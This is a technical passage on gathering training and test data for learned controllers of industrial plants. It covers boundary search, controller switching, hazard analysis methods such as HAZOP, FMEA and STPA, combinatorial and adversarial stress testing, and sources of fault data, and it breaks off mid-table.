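Suppose engineers know that a plant changes regime somewhere within a 100 °C range, and they want to locate the boundary to within 0.1 °C. If they sampled at even intervals, they would need 1,000 samples, spaced 0.1 °C apart. Alternatively, they can test the middle of the range, see which regime the plant is in, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because 100/2¹⁰ is just under 0.1.

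This hundredfold saving depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is exactly one boundary. If the plant changes regime at 30 °C and changes back at 60 °C, both ends of the range are in the same regime, and the method may miss the region in between. A few evenly spaced tests beforehand would reduce this risk. With hysteresis, engineers need two searches, one that approaches each test temperature by warming and one that approaches it by cooling.

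The method also assumes that every test gives the right answer, because a single mistake discards the half that contains the boundary. If each test is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Repeating every test five times and taking the majority raises this to 92%, but requires 50 tests instead of ten. In practice, errors are likely to be most common near the boundary, where the last few tests take place.

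The third assumption is that engineers can choose each test. This is easy in a simulator, but impossible with an existing log and sometimes dangerous on a real plant. If the regime beyond the boundary damages equipment, halving the interval ten times could cause ten failures. Starting from the safe end and moving up 0.1 °C at a time causes only one failure, but may take 999 tests. If the plant can withstand two failures, 45 tests are enough. The engineers take a first step of 4.5 °C and make each later step 0.1 °C shorter. After the first failure, they return to the last safe temperature and go up 0.1 °C at a time.

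If the boundary depends on two variables, such as temperature and flow, it is a curve rather than a single point. Covering both ranges at the same resolution takes a million evenly spaced samples. Repeated halving along each of 1,000 lines takes 10,000 tests, which is a hundredth as many but still far more than with one variable. With three variables, the totals are a billion and 10 million. Engineers can use far fewer lines if the boundary is smooth enough to interpolate between them, but they would need to check that assumption too.

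### Data concentrated near a boundary

Power-grid researchers have long sampled near boundaries. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) found no earlier evidence that this improved the resulting models, so they tested the practice on simulated grids with 39 and 162 nodes.

An operating point, meaning a combination of generator outputs, voltages and loads, counted as secure if all lines and voltages stayed within their limits and oscillations after a small disturbance died out fast enough. The second condition required a damping ratio of at least 3%. The region of interest around the boundary covered damping ratios from 2.75% to 3.25%.

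*Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018) describes a program that first ruled out large regions in which no operating point could meet the limits. The program then used a method the paper calls a directed walk. From 4,000 starting points, it changed the generators' outputs in whichever direction moved the damping ratio towards 3% fastest, taking shorter steps as it got closer. Unlike repeated halving, this method doesn't need a separate search along every line, because it uses the slope of the damping ratio to choose the direction.

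Directed walks put 85% of the samples for the smaller grid and 79% for the larger one inside the region of interest. Spreading samples evenly over all the variables had put only about 3% there. Giraud and colleagues then trained decision trees, which are simple classifiers, on 10,000 points from each of three sources. The table gives the trees' F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

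| Source of training data | 39 nodes, evenly spread test points | 39 nodes, test points near the boundary | 162 nodes, evenly spread test points | 162 nodes, test points near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread points | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Bell-shaped distribution fitted to boundary points | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The three sources look almost equally good on evenly spread test points. Directed walks are clearly better near the boundary, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the same method produced the boundary test points. For the larger grid, the tree trained on the bell-shaped distribution scored 0.97 on test points from that distribution, compared with 0.82 for the tree trained on directed walks.

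Samples near the boundary are more useful when they are balanced between its two sides. In a further test on the larger grid, the directed walks had produced unequal numbers of secure and insecure points, and training on equal numbers instead raised the score near the boundary from 0.59 to 0.85. Giraud and colleagues also advise including points far from the boundary, because their method missed parts of the boundary.

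These datasets contain only steady operating points, so a model trained on them can learn where the boundary lies but not how the grid behaves in the seconds after crossing it.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, concentrated training data near a different sort of boundary. For each step of a planned route, a backward reachable set contains states from which some allowed action is certain to bring the vehicle safely into the next set. States near the edge of a set are far from the planned route, so they are harder to correct. For each step, they drew 60 points near the edge and 40 evenly from the whole set. They used 70 of these 100 points for training and the rest for validation.

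The researchers tested controllers for three routes on a simulated car, with 1,000 runs for each. In every run, the car avoided the obstacles and reached the target. By the rule of three, a controller with this record could still fail in up to 0.3% of similar runs. For one route, 1,000 further runs from a starting region enlarged by 30% also succeeded. But the researchers did not train a controller without the extra edge points, so how much those points contributed is unknown. The car's dynamics were also the same on both sides of the edge, so the result is about recovering from deviations rather than changing regime.

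### One model or several

A single model for all regimes can train on all the data, and what it learns about the coolant in one regime may help in another. However, it smooths and averages the behavior at the boundary between regimes. Separate models avoid this, but each has only its own regime's data, and the system needs a switch to select between them.

Tripathi and Raissi used a separate network for each interval between the ball's bounces. A program tried zero bounces, then one, and so on, each time fitting the networks, the bounce times and the rebound coefficient together. The total error fell from 130,000 with no bounces to 171 with three and 1.5 with four, the correct number. The method estimated the coefficient at 0.8003, against a true value of 0.8, and timed the impacts to within 2 milliseconds. In the pin simulation, it estimated the two friction coefficients with errors of 0.1%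 and 1.7%.

These results are impressive for so few measurements, but the method needs the equations of every regime in advance, except for some constants. It also has to try every possible sequence of regimes. With three possible starting regimes and two ways out of each, a record with ten jumps can require training 3,072 sets of networks.

Other designs learn the regimes from data. *CHyLL* (2025) describes neural hybrid automata, which have separate components for the continuous dynamics, mode selection and transitions. Developers still have to choose a maximum number of modes, so the design cannot add one for a fault they never considered.

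Another option is to learn a smooth quantity that reaches zero at the boundary and let known physics produce the jump. *ContactNets* (2020) does this for colliding objects by learning the distance between their surfaces, which changes smoothly even though their velocities jump on contact. The method produced realistic motion from sparse data, but it assumes that the objects are rigid and do not bounce, and that the equations for their motion between contacts are exact.

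For the cooling loop, the pump's rotor speed could play a similar role. An on/off label would assign the whole coast-down to one regime or the other, while the measured speed shows how far the transition has progressed. Engineers should prefer such a measurement where one exists and reserve labels for sudden changes, such as a valve closing abruptly.

A physical model can also put the jump between regimes in the wrong place. Parmar and colleagues point out that a network added to correct such a model has to cancel the false jump as well as learn the true one, which could be harder than learning without the physical model.

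### Ramping down a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers have tested a compromise between one model and several on a real transition, the end of a tokamak pulse, when operators have to ramp down the plasma's current and energy. Ramping down tends to push the plasma towards several kinds of instability. In a high-performance campaign at JET, most disruptions happened during this phase. Raising the current there by about 15% increased the share of pulses that disrupted from roughly 20% to 50%.

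*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The training set had 311 pulses. Only five were at high performance, far too few to train a separate model, and all five had incomplete ramp-downs.

The researchers built a model from equations for the plasma's energy and particle content, with neural networks for the parts that physics describes poorly. During a ramp-down, the plasma usually leaves H-mode, a regime in which it holds its heat better. The model represents this change with a correction factor for H-mode and a smooth switch that turns the factor off when the heating power falls below a learned threshold. The researchers found that this explicit term improved predictions when data were scarce, although a network could in principle have learned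 the change without it. They trained the model by simulating whole ramp-downs and comparing them with the recorded ones.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the model to plan each ramp-down in advance, and the operators programmed the plan into the machine. The researchers retrained the model as new pulses came in. One early plan ended in a disruption because a small error in the plasma's position made a vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. After the researchers added random position errors to the training simulations, the plans tolerated similar errors.

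The last five pulses all ended at low current and energy. Two of them started from a plasma current of 170 kiloamperes, about 20% above the earlier 140, and the team had no ramp-down data from the higher current. In one of these two, a heating beam failed and an instability was present from the start. The plasma went further outside the predicted range but did not disrupt.

The experiment consisted of nine pulses, and the researchers used two of them to fix a software problem. The plasma's energy at the end was significantly lower than in earlier pulses, but the improvement in current was significant only if those two pulses were left out. The researchers urge caution for this reason, and because a tokamak's condition drifts from day to day. Even so, five successes in a row on real hardware are better evidence than most simulations provide, and they suggest that a model with the right structure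 can learn a transition from very little data.

The timing of the regime change was still hard to predict. In the other 170-kiloampere pulse, the plasma left H-mode earlier than expected, which the researchers attribute to poor control of its shape. The plan succeeded because it had enough margin for this error.

### Switching between controllers

If each regime has its own controller, switching between them can make the plant unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. This can happen when the state has two or more numbers, but not in the simplest cooling loop, whose state is a single number. If one controller multiplies the excess temperature by 0.5 at each step and the other by 0.3, the excess shrinks no matter what order they run in.

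Let p and q be two deviations from normal, such as those of the coolant's temperature and its flow, in suitable units. In an idealised example, the plant behaves as follows:

- With controller A, p(next) = 2·q and q(next) = 0.
- With controller B, p(next) = 0 and q(next) = 2·p.

If the state starts at p = 0 and q = 1, A alone takes it to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0), while B alone takes it straight to (0, 0). Either controller on its own removes any deviation within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with A, the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4) and then (8, 0), doubling in size at every step.

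The reason is that a stable controller may let one deviation grow for a while as it removes another. Here each controller hands over when the deviation has grown, and the other then makes it grow again. Testing the two controllers separately, however thoroughly, would never reveal this repeated growth.

One remedy is to require a minimum time between switches. In the example, two steps are enough, because either controller will have removed the deviation by then. A stronger guarantee is possible if every controller reduces the same measure of total deviation at every step, because the order of switching then doesn't matter. Some sets of controllers, including A and B, have no such measure.

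Engineers can also use hysteresis deliberately. If the plant changes controllers at 10 degrees on the way up and at 5 degrees on the way down, small fluctuations around one threshold can't cause rapid switching. Hysteresis and a minimum time between switches both delay the response to a real change of regime, so a pump trip may need an exception. These precautions matter more for a learned mode detector, because noise can make its output flicker when the plant is near a boundary.

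A switch can also jolt the plant. The output of many controllers depends on a running total of past errors as well as on the current measurement. Suppose the old controller is commanding 3 units of extra pump speed. The new one calculates 1.6 times the excess temperature plus its running total, which starts at zero. If the coolant is 1 degree too warm, the command drops from 3 to 1.6 at the switch. With b = 0.5, the coolant is then 0.7 degrees warmer at the next step than it would have been without the switch.

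Bumpless transfer prevents this by setting the new controller's memory so that its first command equals the old controller's last one. Here, the internal total should start at 1.4, because 1.6 + 1.4 = 3. The new controller then moves gradually to the command it would otherwise have given. Engineers can run a neural network with memory in the background on live measurements before it takes over. This gives it an up-to-date history but does not make the commands match, so they may also have to blend the two controllers' outputs over several steps.

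Bumpless transfer makes the handover smooth but does not prevent the instability in the example with A and B. It can also be the wrong choice in an emergency. If the old command is dangerous, the new controller or its fallback should change that command at once.

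## How can foreseeable edge cases be identified in advance?

Engineers can plan to collect data on a fault or transition only if somebody has thought of it. Safety engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers existed, and they have several methods for listing what could go wrong in a plant. Engineers can turn each entry on such a list into a description of the data a controller needs, although the methods were not designed for this purpose.

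### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team discussion. Primatech, a consultancy, describes it as the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. The team divides the plant into parts called nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, and writes down what each one is meant to do. The cooling loop's main pipe, for example, should carry coolant forwards from the pump to the heat source at a certain rate. For each node, the team then combines each property, such as flow, with guide words like "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences, checks whether the existing safeguards are adequate, and suggests changes.

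The work is tedious, but it makes people consider deviations they would not have raised unprompted. The University of Idaho publishes a grid of guide words that also covers time, with deviations such as a step that comes too late or is skipped. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, also has guide words for clock time and sequence. These are useful for transitions, where every reading can be normal even though events happen in the wrong order.

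"Pump restarts late" is a useful finding for a plant designer but too vague for someone who has to collect data. A data requirement should name the variables to record, their ranges, the length of the recording and the action the controller should take. The table lists these details for the cooling loop, using illustrative numbers. The values for a real loop would come from its design.

| Deviation and possible cause | Variables | Ranges and duration | Expected action |
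|---|---|---|---|
| No flow: a valve closes while the pump is running | Flow, pump speed, valve position, temperature | Closing times of 1 to 60 seconds; until the coolant is cooling down | Shut off the heat source, then stop the pump |
| Less flow: the pump trips | Flow, rotor speed, heat load, temperature | Heat loads of 10% to 110% of normal; from one minute before the trip until the temperature settles | Cut the heat load to what natural circulation can remove |
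| Reverse flow: natural circulation starts in the wrong direction | Flow with its direction, temperature on both sides of the heat source | Reverse flow of up to 10% of the pumped flow; until it stops | Cut the heat load, and restart the pump only once the reverse flow has stopped |
| Sensor reads high: a thermometer drifts or jumps | Readings from three thermometers, pump speed | Errors of 0.5 to 10 degrees, both sudden and gradual; until the temperature settles | Follow the middle reading and report the faulty thermometer |
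| Pump restarts late after a trip | Time since the trip, rotor speed, speed command, temperature | Delays of 1 to 15 minutes; until the coolant is back at its set point | Raise the pump speed gradually |
| Wrong order: the heat source comes on before the pump | Heat load, flow, temperature, time of each command | Heat 1 to 120 seconds early; until the flow is steady | Shut off the heat source until the coolant is flowing |

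Filling in the table already exposes gaps. A tripped pump belongs under "less flow" because natural circulation keeps the coolant moving, so "no flow" needs a different cause and separate data. Many flow meters measure the rate of flow but not its direction. A log from such a meter would show reverse flow as slow forward flow, so the loop would need a meter that also measures direction before anyone could collect data on reverse flow.

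Engineers can often calculate the ranges. Suppose the loop's only thermometer reads d degrees too high. With the usual values (a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and K = 1.2), the temperature settles where

x = 1.1·x − 0.5·1.2·(x + d)

which gives x = −1.2·d. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees high, the coolant ends up 6 degrees too cold, but the log shows it only 1 degree below the set point. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the thermometer reads 12.5 degrees low, the coolant settles 15 degrees above the set point, where the heat source should shut off, while the log shows an excess of 2.5 degrees. The data on low readings should therefore include errors of at least 12.5 degrees. The longest restart delay comes from a similar calculation. If the coolant warms by 1 degree per minute without the pump, it reaches the limit after 15 minutes.

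### Failure modes and their effects

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the plant's components instead of from deviations. As Thomas (2012) describes in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, engineers list the components, then the ways each could fail, then the causes and effects of each failure. A common extension also ranks the failures by severity and probability. In one example, a valve that sticks closed cuts off the water supply, so this failure ranks as very highly critical despite its low probability. The valve is more likely to stick open, but that failure ranks low because it causes only a false trip.

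The method is useful for separating different failures that share a name. A "pump failure" in the cooling loop can mean that the pump trips, seizes, fails to start or runs at the wrong speed. A tripped pump coasts down over 30 seconds, while a seized one stops almost at once, so recordings of trips do not train the controller to handle a seizure.

In FMEA, engineers consider one failure at a time. With fault trees, they can cover combinations of failures by starting from an accident and working backwards through its possible causes. Thomas reproduces an early example from Bell Laboratories, in which a hot-water tank ruptures only if the relief valve fails and the heating also fails to shut off. But the method includes no procedure for finding the causes and no way to confirm that engineers have found them all.

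Components that work as specified can also contribute to accidents. At Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, an indicator lamp suggested that a relief valve was closed when it was stuck open. The lamp met its specification, but the specification was wrong. An analysis that considered only broken parts would have given engineers no reason to examine the lamp.

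### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem, which makes it a natural fit for learned controllers. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the cooling loop, a loss could be damage to the heat source, and a hazard could be coolant more than 15 degrees above the set point.
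2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, or why a safe action might not be carried out.

In the third step, engineers consider four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For "raise the pump speed", the results might be:

- **Not provided:** the heat load jumps and the controller does not speed up the pump.
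- **Provided:** the controller speeds up the pump when a blocked inlet has starved it of coolant, and damages it.
- **Wrong time or order:** the controller responds only after the coolant has overheated.
- **Wrong duration:** the controller slows the pump as soon as the reading falls, while the heat source is still hot.

Each entry has to include its context, because almost any action is safe in some conditions. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which must act on landing but could cause an accident during a normal take-off. An entry should be included even if safeguards already exist, because they may fail too.

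Pairing actions with contexts is especially useful for training data. For example, a list of unsafe steering actions near obstacles could have revealed that the data Yu and colleagues used lacked varied steering. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used STPA to choose the conditions for their stunt-driving tests.

The third step is fairly mechanical, but the fourth depends more on imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the fourth step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Thomas is one of STPA's main developers, so he has a stake in criticizing older methods, but the Three Mile Island example supports his criticisms. In practice the methods overlap, and for a plant with one pump it is practical to use several.

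### The nuclear industry's list of initiating events

Nuclear designers combine these methods into a single list of postulated initiating events, which are the failures and errors that could start an accident. A safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends drawing on HAZOP, FMEA, lists for similar plants, operating experience and probability estimates. The list should cover partial failures, equipment that starts when it should not, and operator errors such as faulty maintenance. Each event includes the failures it causes. For example, if part of the electrical system fails, designers must assume that everything it powers is also lost.

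Designers then group events that threaten the plant in a similar way and need similar protection. The loss of one feedwater pump, the loss of all of them and certain pipe breaks can all belong to the group "loss of main feedwater". Designers also sort events by frequency. The IAEA gives the trip of one or more coolant pumps as an example of an event expected during a plant's life, and a seized pump as an example of a rarer accident. Designers analyze a few bounding scenarios from each category, chosen to be at least as demanding as everything else in it.

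Developers of learned controllers can copy most of this, but they can't rely on bounding scenarios. If an emergency cooling system can remove the heat from the largest pipe break, engineers can often show that it can cope with smaller ones. But a neural network that handles a complete pump trip may still mishandle a pump running at half speed, because its actions may not change smoothly or consistently with the severity of the fault. Its training data therefore have to include the milder cases too.

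The IAEA recommends assuming a steady state before each initiating event, although it says the list should cover every mode of normal operation, including shutdown. It also lets designers exclude events during very brief operating modes if careful analysis shows that those events add negligibly to the risk. But for a learned controller, a pump trip halfway through start-up needs its own entry, because it is a different condition from a trip in steady running.

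### Testing combinations of conditions

A list of single events leads to a much longer list of combinations. Suppose engineers choose five factors for the cooling loop, each with four levels:

- heat load: 50%, 75%, 100% or 110% of normal
- river water: cold, cool, warm or hot
- pump: healthy, worn, coasting down or stopped
- thermometer: correct, high, low or stuck
- operation: start-up, steady running, load change or shutdown

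Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. There are ten ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, so there are only 160 pairs to cover. Each test sets all five factors and therefore covers ten pairs, so 16 tests cover all 160 if no pair repeats.

Such a set of tests is called an orthogonal array, and MIT OpenCourseWare lists the one needed here, with 16 rows and up to five factors at four levels. In an array of strength t, every choice of t columns contains each combination of levels equally often. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review, gives the number of repetitions as N/sᵗ, where N is the number of tests and s the number of levels. With t = 2, this is 16/4² = 1, so each pair appears exactly once. No smaller set could work, because two four-level factors alone have 16 combinations.

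The case for testing pairs is that most software failures have simple causes. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies from 1999 to 2004, and that nearly all involved no more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40% of a web server's failures depended on a single value and another 30% on a pair, while combinations of up to three accounted for almost 90%.

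On those figures, testing every pair would still miss up to 30% of the failures. The 16 tests for the cooling loop cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, so they have a three in four chance of missing a fault that needs one particular triple. The smallest set of tests that covers every triple has 64. Learned controllers may also need more tests than web servers do, because a neural network can combine all its inputs at once, so the same percentages may not apply.

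Tests can also include a pair of conditions without showing how they interact. If the heat source shuts off in the first seconds of every test with a stopped pump, the thermometer fault in those tests has no time to affect the result. Some combinations may be impossible, and engineers who delete them must check that they have not also deleted the only test of some other pair. Testing only four levels of heat load also misses a narrow range between 75% and 100% in which the loop oscillates.

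Tables of levels also ignore order and timing. If a thermometer sticks before the pump trips, the reading stays normal while the coolant heats up. If it sticks ten minutes after the trip, the reading stays high even after the coolant has recovered. The table lists both cases under the same levels, "stuck" and "stopped". Running a list of events forwards and then backwards puts every pair in both orders, so covering order can take few runs when all the sequences are physically possible. Timing is harder to cover because the gap between two events can be two seconds or two hours.

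### Letting a program search for failures

Engineers choose combination tests before seeing any results. An automated search uses each result to choose the next test, usually in a simulator.

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a stated requirement. For the cooling loop, the requirement could be that the coolant stays less than 15 degrees above the set point. The program gives each run a score, such as 15 minus the highest excess temperature, and changes the disturbances to lower the score. A score of zero or less is a failure. The score helps guide the search because a run that reached 14 degrees above the set point is more promising than one that reached 3, although both passed.

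For example, under the usual controller the loop follows

x(next) = 0.5·x + w

where w is the number of degrees that disturbances add in a step. If w can never exceed 7, the excess stays below 14 and the loop is safe. If w can be as high as 8, four such steps in a row take the excess to 8, 12, 14 and then 15. Random tests would rarely produce such a run of extremes, while a search guided by the score moves towards it. In a more complicated plant, a search that finds nothing may simply have looked in the wrong place.

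The failures that falsification finds may be extremely unlikely. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely path to a failure. Often a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances, with a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable choice. Suppose w varies independently at each step, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero and a standard deviation of 3. A single surge of 15 degrees takes the excess to 15, but so does a series of surges that doubles at each step and ends with 1.4, 2.8, 5.6 and 11.25 degrees. The series is about 23 times as likely, so it is the better one to include in the data.

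Rare-event simulation estimates how often failures occur. One version, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into levels. Suppose one run in a million reaches the temperature limit, and engineers choose six levels, ending at the limit, so that one run in ten goes on from each level to the next. They simulate 1,000 runs to the first level, start 1,000 more from the states in which runs reached it, and repeat this for each level. Multiplying the six fractions gives the overall probability, with a typical error of about 23% in ideal conditions. This takes 6,000 short runs, while direct simulation would need about 18 million full runs for the same accuracy. However, the estimate is unreliable if the assumed probabilities of the disturbances are wrong, and the plant's records may not be enough to determine them.

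### Worst cases for learned network controllers

An unrestricted search for bad results tends to find conditions in which no controller could succeed. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) avoid this in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* by searching for conditions with high regret, the gap between the learned controller's performance and the best performance achievable in the same conditions. If a network link fails completely, every controller does badly, so the regret is small.

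ReGuard has two levels. One uses reinforcement learning to change the network's conditions step by step, within limits that the operators set. The other runs reference methods on each resulting sequence and uses the best result as a stand-in for the optimum. These methods may fall short of the optimum, so the true regret is at least as large as the measured regret. The search therefore gives a lower limit on the worst-case regret. An upper limit would require knowing how far both the search and the reference methods fall short of the best possible result.

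The researchers tested three published controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage controls how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

| Controller | Average gap on normal traces | Average gap in the scenarios ReGuard found | Compared with the best rival search | Gap removed by the first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 7.0 times as large | 85.0% |
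| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 1.6 times as large | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 6.2 times as large | 79.1% |

Normal traces would have shown almost no sign of these failures in Sage and Park. In one scenario, with a fast link and occasional lost packets, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional method. Many of the worst scenarios exposed the same few mistakes, such as Park sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. For Pensieve and Sage, random sampling was the strongest competing method and did better than three published search methods. Engineers should therefore try random sampling as a baseline before using anything more elaborate.

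The figures for Pensieve need some caution because they are measured against an "oracle" that plans several steps ahead. If the oracle knows the future bandwidth, as its name suggests, no real controller could close the whole gap.

ReGuard also compares the controller's actions with those of the successful reference and derives simple rules that make the controller more or less aggressive in risky states and don't change its behavior elsewhere. The last column of the table shows the effect of these rules. Retraining Sage on difficult scenarios worked less well, recovering only part of the lost throughput and making Sage worse in normal conditions. Finding an edge case and adding it to the training data therefore does not guarantee an improvement.

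Hè and colleagues changed the network's conditions rather than the controller's inputs. Changing the inputs directly can produce impossible observations, such as heavy packet loss on an uncongested link. The equivalent for the cooling loop would be a search that finds failures at physically impossible temperatures. But ReGuard varied only bandwidth, loss, delay and workload, so it could not have found a type of fault that nobody had built in.

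### Can a list be shown to be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can prove a list complete. HAZOP depends on the team's knowledge, FMEA on its list of failure modes, and automated search on the simulator. For example, a team that has never heard of reverse natural circulation may mark it "not credible".

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object more specifically that people list conditions they find difficult, such as fog and rain, but a neural network may fail under entirely different ones. In their example, an image recognition program mistakes street art on a building for a bus. They argue that relying too heavily on human descriptions of the operating domain creates false confidence, and propose examining the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. This is a good reason to combine hazard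 analysis with automated search, which tests the actual controller. But Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible their proposal is. It also requires a trained model, and engineers need a list of edge cases before they collect the training data.

The best reply to the objection is that even an incomplete list has the modest benefit of making known omissions visible. If the row for reverse flow has no data, a reviewer can ask why and restrict the operating domain or require a fallback. Without the list, the gap would be hidden among 315 million samples.

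Engineers can also estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose two teams analyze the cooling loop separately. The first finds 30 hazards, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards, so if it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain unidentified. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimate is probably too low, because two teams with similar training will overlook the same obscure hazards.

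A language model could serve as an additional team, since it can fill in a guide-word table quickly and its training data may include accidents that the engineers have never read about. Engineers can test its value by giving it the plant's design without the incident history and counting how many of the recorded incidents its list covers. This is a better measure than the number of rows it produces. The incidents should be unpublished, because published ones may have been in the training data. The same test works for a human team that has not seen the records.

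### Known and unknown scenarios

The automotive standard ISO 21448 accounts for this uncertainty in its method. The older ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults. Chandra Shekar and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers insufficient performance without any fault, for example when a learned controller meets a road surface it was never tuned for. A condition that can cause this is called a triggering condition. In the cooling loop, a tripped pump would fall under ISO 26262, and an unusually warm river under ISO 21448.

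ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. They can make a known unsafe scenario safe by improving the system, or avoid it by restricting where the system operates. They use analysis, varied testing and monitoring to find as many unknown unsafe scenarios as possible, and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

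An incident can reveal an unsafe scenario that nobody knew about. A near miss can do the same with less harm, but only if somebody records it. For the cooling loop, engineers could save the full data whenever the coolant passes 12 degrees above the set point, an operator takes manual control or the fallback acts. They should keep the raw readings and check whether each event was already on the hazard list. If it wasn't, working out which guide word or missing variable would have revealed it may uncover related gaps.

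Waymo's repeated closed-lane incidents show that a scenario can remain unsafe after developers know about it. Developers should move a scenario to the safe group only after the fix has passed tests on new examples. Retraining can also move scenarios out of the safe group, as it did when Sage got worse in normal conditions, so developers have to rerun the old tests after every update.

Near misses also provide a direct check on the list. If three of the last 20 had no matching entry, the list covers roughly 85% of the near misses that occur in practice. Common events dominate this percentage, so it could be high even if the list lacks a rare condition that would destroy the plant.

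## Where can data on failures and extremes come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Engineers need data on each fault that a controller should handle. Real faults provide the most trustworthy data, but there are few of them. Simulators and generative models can produce any number of examples, but engineers usually check these tools against normal operation, where measurements are plentiful, so the tools are least validated under the fault conditions they are needed to reproduce.

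| Source | What it supplies | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses and incident records | The plant's real behavior under real faults | Waiting for events, then matching reports to sensor data | Records end when protection acts, and show the operators' response |
| Records from similar plants | More real faults | Agreements to share data, and conversion between plants | Other equipment may respond faster, slower or more strongly |
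| Test rigs | Measured faults on demand | Building and instrumenting the rig | A small loop has different flows and timing |
| Faults staged in the plant | The plant's own response | Lost production, wear and some danger | Only the mild versions are safe to stage |
| Physics simulators | Any fault that the equations can represent | Building and validating the model | The equations may be wrong in the regime nobody has measured |
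| Generative models | Realistic camera images of rare scenes | Computing time and quality checks | Impossible motion, image errors, and gaps copied from the training data |

### Real events

Near misses can reveal effects that nobody thought to model. Developers can find more of them by searching ordinary logs for moments that the learned controller would have handled badly. *World Engine* (2026) does this for a driving system's planner, which chooses the car's path over the next few seconds. It runs the planner on recorded scenes and flags those in which the chosen path hits something or leaves the road, even if the human driver had no trouble. The other vehicles in this check repeat their recorded movements, so some of the flagged collisions might not happen in real traffic, where the other drivers could brake.

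Similar plants are another source of failure data. If a company runs 20 cooling loops and each has one pump trip per decade, together they supply two trips a year. Pooling data works best when the same physics applies everywhere, as when the AI weather model learned about strong cyclones in one ocean from storms in another. It works less well across different equipment. The disruption predictor trained on one tokamak gave accurate early warnings for only half of the pulses on another.

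Timing often differs between loops. Suppose the pumps in the other loops have heavy flywheels and coast for 90 seconds after a trip instead of 30. A controller trained on their records may cut the heat load too slowly. Engineers can correct for this by measuring time as a fraction of the coast-down time, but only if they know the flywheels differ.

### Test rigs and staged faults

A test rig is a smaller or simpler copy of a plant that engineers can afford to damage. Its size changes its behavior. In natural circulation, for example, the coolant's speed follows

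speed² ∝ height × temperature difference / flow resistance

If a test rig is a quarter of the plant's height, with the same temperature difference and flow resistance, its coolant moves at half the speed. If its pipes are also a quarter as long, the coolant goes round in half the time. A controller trained on uncorrected rig data would learn dynamics twice as fast as the plant's. A small rig also loses a larger share of its heat through its walls, which is harder to correct for.

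Sensor faults are the easiest failures to stage in the plant itself, because software can falsify a reading without touching the equipment. But the controller has to be running on the false readings while the data is recorded. With a thermometer that reads 5 degrees high, for example, the cooling loop's log shows coolant 1 degree below the set point. If engineers instead add 5 degrees to every temperature in a normal log, the edited log shows coolant 5 degrees too warm and a pump at its usual speed, a combination the controller would never produce.

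### Training with faulty sensors

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), Xu, Fu and colleagues tested how much injected sensor faults can help with heating and cooling control in buildings. They placed two neural networks in front of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. One predicts the indoor temperature from the last 20 readings and control actions. The other compares this prediction with the sensor's reading and passes the more believable value to the controller.

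The researchers replaced 10% of the readings in the predictor's training data, and 30% of those in the selector's input history, with random values between 10 and 40 °C. In preliminary experiments, a small share of faulty readings had produced better predictions than either clean data or frequent faults. They explain that too much noise in a network's inputs makes training less likely to settle on a good solution.

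They then tested the system in EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, with August weather from Riverside, California. The table shows how often the temperature left the comfortable range of 20 to 24.4 °C. The figures for the larger building are averages over its four zones.

| Share of readings replaced | One zone, ordinary controller | One zone, with the two networks | Four zones, ordinary controller | Four zones, with the two networks |
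|---|---|---|---|---|
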